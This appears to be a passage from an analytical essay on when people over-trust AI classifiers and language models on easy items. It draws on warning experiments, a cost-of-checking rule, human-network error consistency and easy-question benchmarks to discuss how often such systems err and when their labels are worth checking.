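| 1 (175 people) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
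| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI labels at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, people who had read about errors accepted fewer wrong labels than people who had read nothing. In the first experiment, the group told about the 20% error rate accepted fewer wrong labels on average than the group told about the accuracy rate, but the difference was not significant. Only the error-rate group differed significantly from the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the trials with the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude from this experiment that stressing the error rate works better than stressing the accuracy rate.

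The third experiment repeated the general warning from the second, and the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that it still helped afterwards, because warned people then did about as well as those who had never seen the AI's labels, while unwarned people did worse. The support for this is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly at that stage.

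Where the warnings worked, warned people made about as many mistakes as unwarned people on samples that the AI had labelled correctly, so the warnings did not have the drawback of the saliency maps. This is probably because anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was in the majority, so people who doubted a correct label could check it and then accept it. Participants who forecast a classifier's label have no label to check, so those who expect more errors will wrongly forecast some where the classifier is correct.

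The samples were easy, yet in the third experiment people with the AI's wrong label made eight or nine times as many mistakes as people without it. Evidently, people can miss an error even on an item they could easily judge themselves.

None of the three experiments varied familiarity or asked participants to forecast the AI's answers. All participants had learned the same rule a few minutes earlier, and Vicente and Matute invented the disease so that prior knowledge would play no part. The warnings might work differently on categories that people have known for years. A general warning does not identify where the errors are, so someone who believes that a classifier fails only on hard pictures could take it seriously, study every terrier, and still not expect a mistake on the barn. The "black box" description that Dreyfuss and Raux used comes closer to addressing that belief because it discourages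 people from thinking of the system as human-like.

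## When it is a mistake to expect correct answers on easy categories

Making people expect more errors helps only if they were expecting too few. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of photographs from familiar categories and 75% of photographs from unfamiliar ones. Someone who believes exactly this expects more correct answers on familiar categories, which fits the expectation claim, but doesn't over-trust the classifier. Their belief is calibrated, meaning that the classifier is right as often as they think it is.

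Now suppose this person has to predict whether the classifier will be right on each photograph, and can't tell which ones it will get wrong.

| Way of forecasting | Familiar: forecasts that come true | Familiar: errors foreseen | Unfamiliar: forecasts that come true | Unfamiliar: errors foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 95% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| "Wrong" at random, as often as the classifier errs | 90.5% | 5% | 62.5% | 25% |
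| Always "wrong" | 5% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

If a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, always forecasting "correct" is the best strategy for both kinds of category, even though it never catches an error.

A clue can change this, but less easily for familiar categories. Suppose an odd background is ten times as common among the classifier's errors as among its correct answers. By Bayes' rule, seeing one raises the chance of an error from 25% to 77% on an unfamiliar photograph, but only from 5% to 34% on a familiar one. A sensible forecaster should predict an error on the unfamiliar photograph and still predict a correct answer on the familiar one. The forecaster will then foresee fewer errors and more correct answers on familiar categories. This is the familiarity interaction, and it occurs here without the forecaster projecting anything or holding any false belief.

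### When a label is worth checking

A mislabelled barn in a holiday album costs almost nothing, while a mislabelled mushroom can kill someone. Let *p* be the chance that a label is wrong, *L* the cost of missing an error, and *C* the cost of checking. Accepting the label unchecked has an expected cost of *pL*. Checking costs *C* whether or not the label is wrong, and let us assume for now that a check always finds the error. Checking is then worthwhile when:

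*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *L*/*C* > 1/*p*

In the example, a familiar label is worth checking if missing an error is more than 20 times as bad as having to do a check. For an unfamiliar label, the threshold is only 4 times. If missing an error is ten times as bad as doing a check, the best policy is to check the terriers and accept the barns. Someone who does this will miss every error on barns without relying on the classifier too much. If missing an error is 50 times as bad, accepting the barns unchecked is a mistake, even for someone who correctly believes that 95% of those labels are right.

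Overestimating a classifier's accuracy does harm only when it changes whether someone checks its answers. A person who thinks the classifier is right about 99% of barns will start checking them when a missed error is 100 times as bad as the effort of a check, but they should start at 20 times. Between 20 and 100, they skip checks they should make. Below 20 or above 100, they make the same decisions as someone with a calibrated belief.

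Familiarity also makes checks faster and more effective. Suppose a person needs 2 seconds to check a barn and recognises 90% of the errors, but needs 10 seconds to check a terrier and recognises only half. Checking 100 barns takes 200 seconds and catches 4.5 of 5 errors on average, while checking 100 terriers takes 1,000 seconds and catches 12.5 of 25. The person catches nearly twice as many errors per minute on barns, and so should check them first if time is short, even though the classifier is much more reliable on them.

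Always expecting the true label was a poor strategy in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where two labels in three were wrong. Someone who always picked the other label would have scored 67%, and checking a label would have been worthwhile if missing an error were more than one and a half times as bad as having to check. But participants couldn't have known how often the labels were wrong, and the same expectation could be reasonable for a classifier that someone would actually use.

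### Whether classifiers fail on the pictures that people find hard

The 95% and 75% in the example assume that a classifier does better where people do better. For real image classifiers this is partly true. Researchers measure it with error consistency, written κ, which compares how often a person and a classifier are both right or both wrong about the same image with how often this would happen by chance:

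κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested vision models on images unlike their training data, found values between 0.15 and 0.45.

Suppose a person and a classifier each label 90% of images correctly. They would agree on 82% by chance. With a κ of 0.15, the person also gets about 24% of the classifier's errors wrong, and with a κ of 0.45, about 51%. If their errors were unrelated, the figure would be 10%. So the person's own difficulty with an image helps predict the classifier's errors, but the person correctly labels half to three-quarters of the images that the classifier gets wrong.

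People's errors are more like other people's than like a network's. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) confirmed this by reanalysing an earlier comparison of people with 52 networks on corrupted photographs. The margins of error were too wide to distinguish the networks from one another, so we can't tell from the data which network's errors are most like a person's.

Difficulty can show up in processing time as well as in error rates. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) describes a network whose processing time varies from image to image. On small photographs from ten categories, it tended to take longer on the ones that people took longer to label. The link held even among 3,565 images that every person had labelled identically, with a correlation of 0.213. Even among easy images, then, some seem to be harder than others for both people and networks,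 but the correlation is too weak to predict much about any one photograph.

Other measurements suggest that images can be hard for networks without being hard for people. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) examined how similarly different models represent the same image. This similarity was more closely related to how hard the image was for models than to how easily people recognised, named or remembered it. In a much smaller comparison, *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) found two photographs out of ten on which a network had low confidence and people had medium to high confidence.

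Images that many models misclassify are not necessarily hard for everyone. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin photographs that every tested model misclassified, when chance would produce about 0 to 3. The paper suggests that the images may be unclear, that training may have introduced biases, or that the models may share data and designs. A dermatologist could see that a photograph is unclear, but could not tell from the photograph that the training data was biased.

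There is less evidence about whole categories. *TopoMap* (2025) sorted images into clusters and asked people to tell pairs of clusters apart. On one dataset, people and networks tended to be accurate on the same pairs. On a second dataset, the relationship was weaker and mostly fell just short of statistical significance.

People and networks may make different mistakes even when both confuse the same two categories. In a study with 31 participants, *The Confusion is Real* (2026) found that people often labelled pictures of girls as women but seldom labelled women as girls, while networks made both mistakes. Many of the pictures of women showed them in bikinis, so a network may have learned to identify women by their bikinis and labelled fully clothed women as girls. A person who knows that the two categories are hard to separate would expect some errors, but probably wouldn't expect a network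 to label a woman as a girl because she is fully clothed.

### Language models and easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether language models can be relied on to answer easy questions correctly. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, they studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, an estimate of how often people would expect an average person to get it wrong.

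The models were right less often on harder questions, and the correlation was high in nearly every case. ChatGPT 3.5 had shown almost no such pattern on school mathematics, but the questions here covered a much wider range, including sums with 100 digits. So people were right to expect more correct answers on easy questions, but wrong if they thought the models could be relied on there. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The one clear exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on easy science questions.

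Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the failures still happened, but not how often.

Some apparent failures on easy questions are faults in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) manually reviewed popular sets of simple questions and found that wrong answer keys and badly written questions caused most of the apparent errors on most of them. Even after the faulty questions were removed, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every set. Models' mistakes also don't always resemble human ones. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people found them easy.

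By late 2026, the best models had become far more accurate on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026; not the Kelly of the trivia experiment) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

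The exam also measures consistency. Its questions come in 136 families of four: an original and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models passed 86% of families on average. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

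In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families, the chance of getting all 16 answers right (0.978^16). Instead, its errors all fell in the 7.6% of cases where it failed a family, and in those cases about 29% of its answers were wrong, or four or five out of 16.

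Under the cost rule, an error rate of 2.2% justifies a check when a missed error is at least about 45 times as bad as having to do the check. At an error rate of 29%, it only has to be 3.5 times as bad. A person who knew which families had high error rates would check those much more readily than the rest, but all the families look easy.

People can partly anticipate errors from the type of question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%, according to Faisal. People count a few mugs without effort, so their own experience gives them no reason to suspect that a model might miscount them.

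These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once, and if a failure would look absurd. They were looking for questions whose difficulty differs between people and models, so the exam can't measure how closely the two match in general. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models' scores. Someone who expected Astra to do at least as well as a person on these questions would have been right on average.

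### Errors that come without a warning

An easy picture gives people no reason to suspect an error. If they check only the labels on pictures they find hard, they will look where errors are most frequent but miss all the errors on easy pictures.

Expecting correct answers on easy categories becomes less useful if a classifier improves mainly on hard pictures, as GPT-4 did on hard questions. As an example, two invented classifiers each label 900 easy pictures and 100 hard ones.

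| | Older classifier | Newer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the easy pictures | 27 (3%) | 27 (3%) |
| Errors on the hard pictures | 30 (30%) | 5 (5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Share of errors caught by checking only the hard pictures | 53% | 16% |

The person in this example is right that the easy pictures are safer with both classifiers. But with the newer one, five out of six errors are on pictures the person never checks. Catching those 27 errors would require checking 900 labels, or about 33 per error. That may not be worth the effort, in which case the right decision is to knowingly accept the errors.

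Experience doesn't easily correct the belief that a model is always right on easy items. A user of one of the weaker LLaMA models would soon have seen it fail an easy question, but someone who asks Astra 30 unrelated questions like those in the exam has about an even chance of seeing no mistakes. Stopping checking after 30 correct answers is natural and, for many purposes, sensible. It is a mistake when an error would be serious, because 30 correct answers aren't enough to distinguish a model that errs once in 50 questions from one that errs once in 1,000.

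### Average accuracy and a particular category

People who expect a classifier to do better on easy categories will usually be right about its average accuracy on them, but they can still be badly wrong about a single category, such as barns. For example, a classifier that is right on 95% of photographs across ten equally common familiar categories could be right on 99% in nine of them and only 59% of barns.

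Someone whose overall expectation is perfectly calibrated will still make mistakes in both directions if they apply the average to every category. If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to make a check, they will accept every barn unchecked, although the benefit of checking barns would be about four times the burden. If missing an error is 50 times as bad, they will check all ten categories, although in nine of them the burden of checking is twice the benefit.

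A small sample is enough to reveal a problem this large. If 41% of barn labels are wrong, a sample of ten will include at least three errors about 85% of the time. If only 5% are wrong, that will happen about 1% of the time. Confirming that a category is very safe takes a much larger sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of barn labels are wrong, a person would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors.

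A category's accuracy is also an average, so it may hide a group of items on which the classifier nearly always fails. *BrainBench* (2026) gave eight language models 100 common-sense questions, five in each category. All eight models always answered ten of the questions correctly and always failed three others. One category, about actions that defeat their own purpose, contained questions of both kinds. If a network relies on bikinis to recognise women, as *The Confusion is Real* suggests it might, someone who tested it only on beach photographs would find that it recognises women very well, but would not learn how it classifies a woman in a coat.
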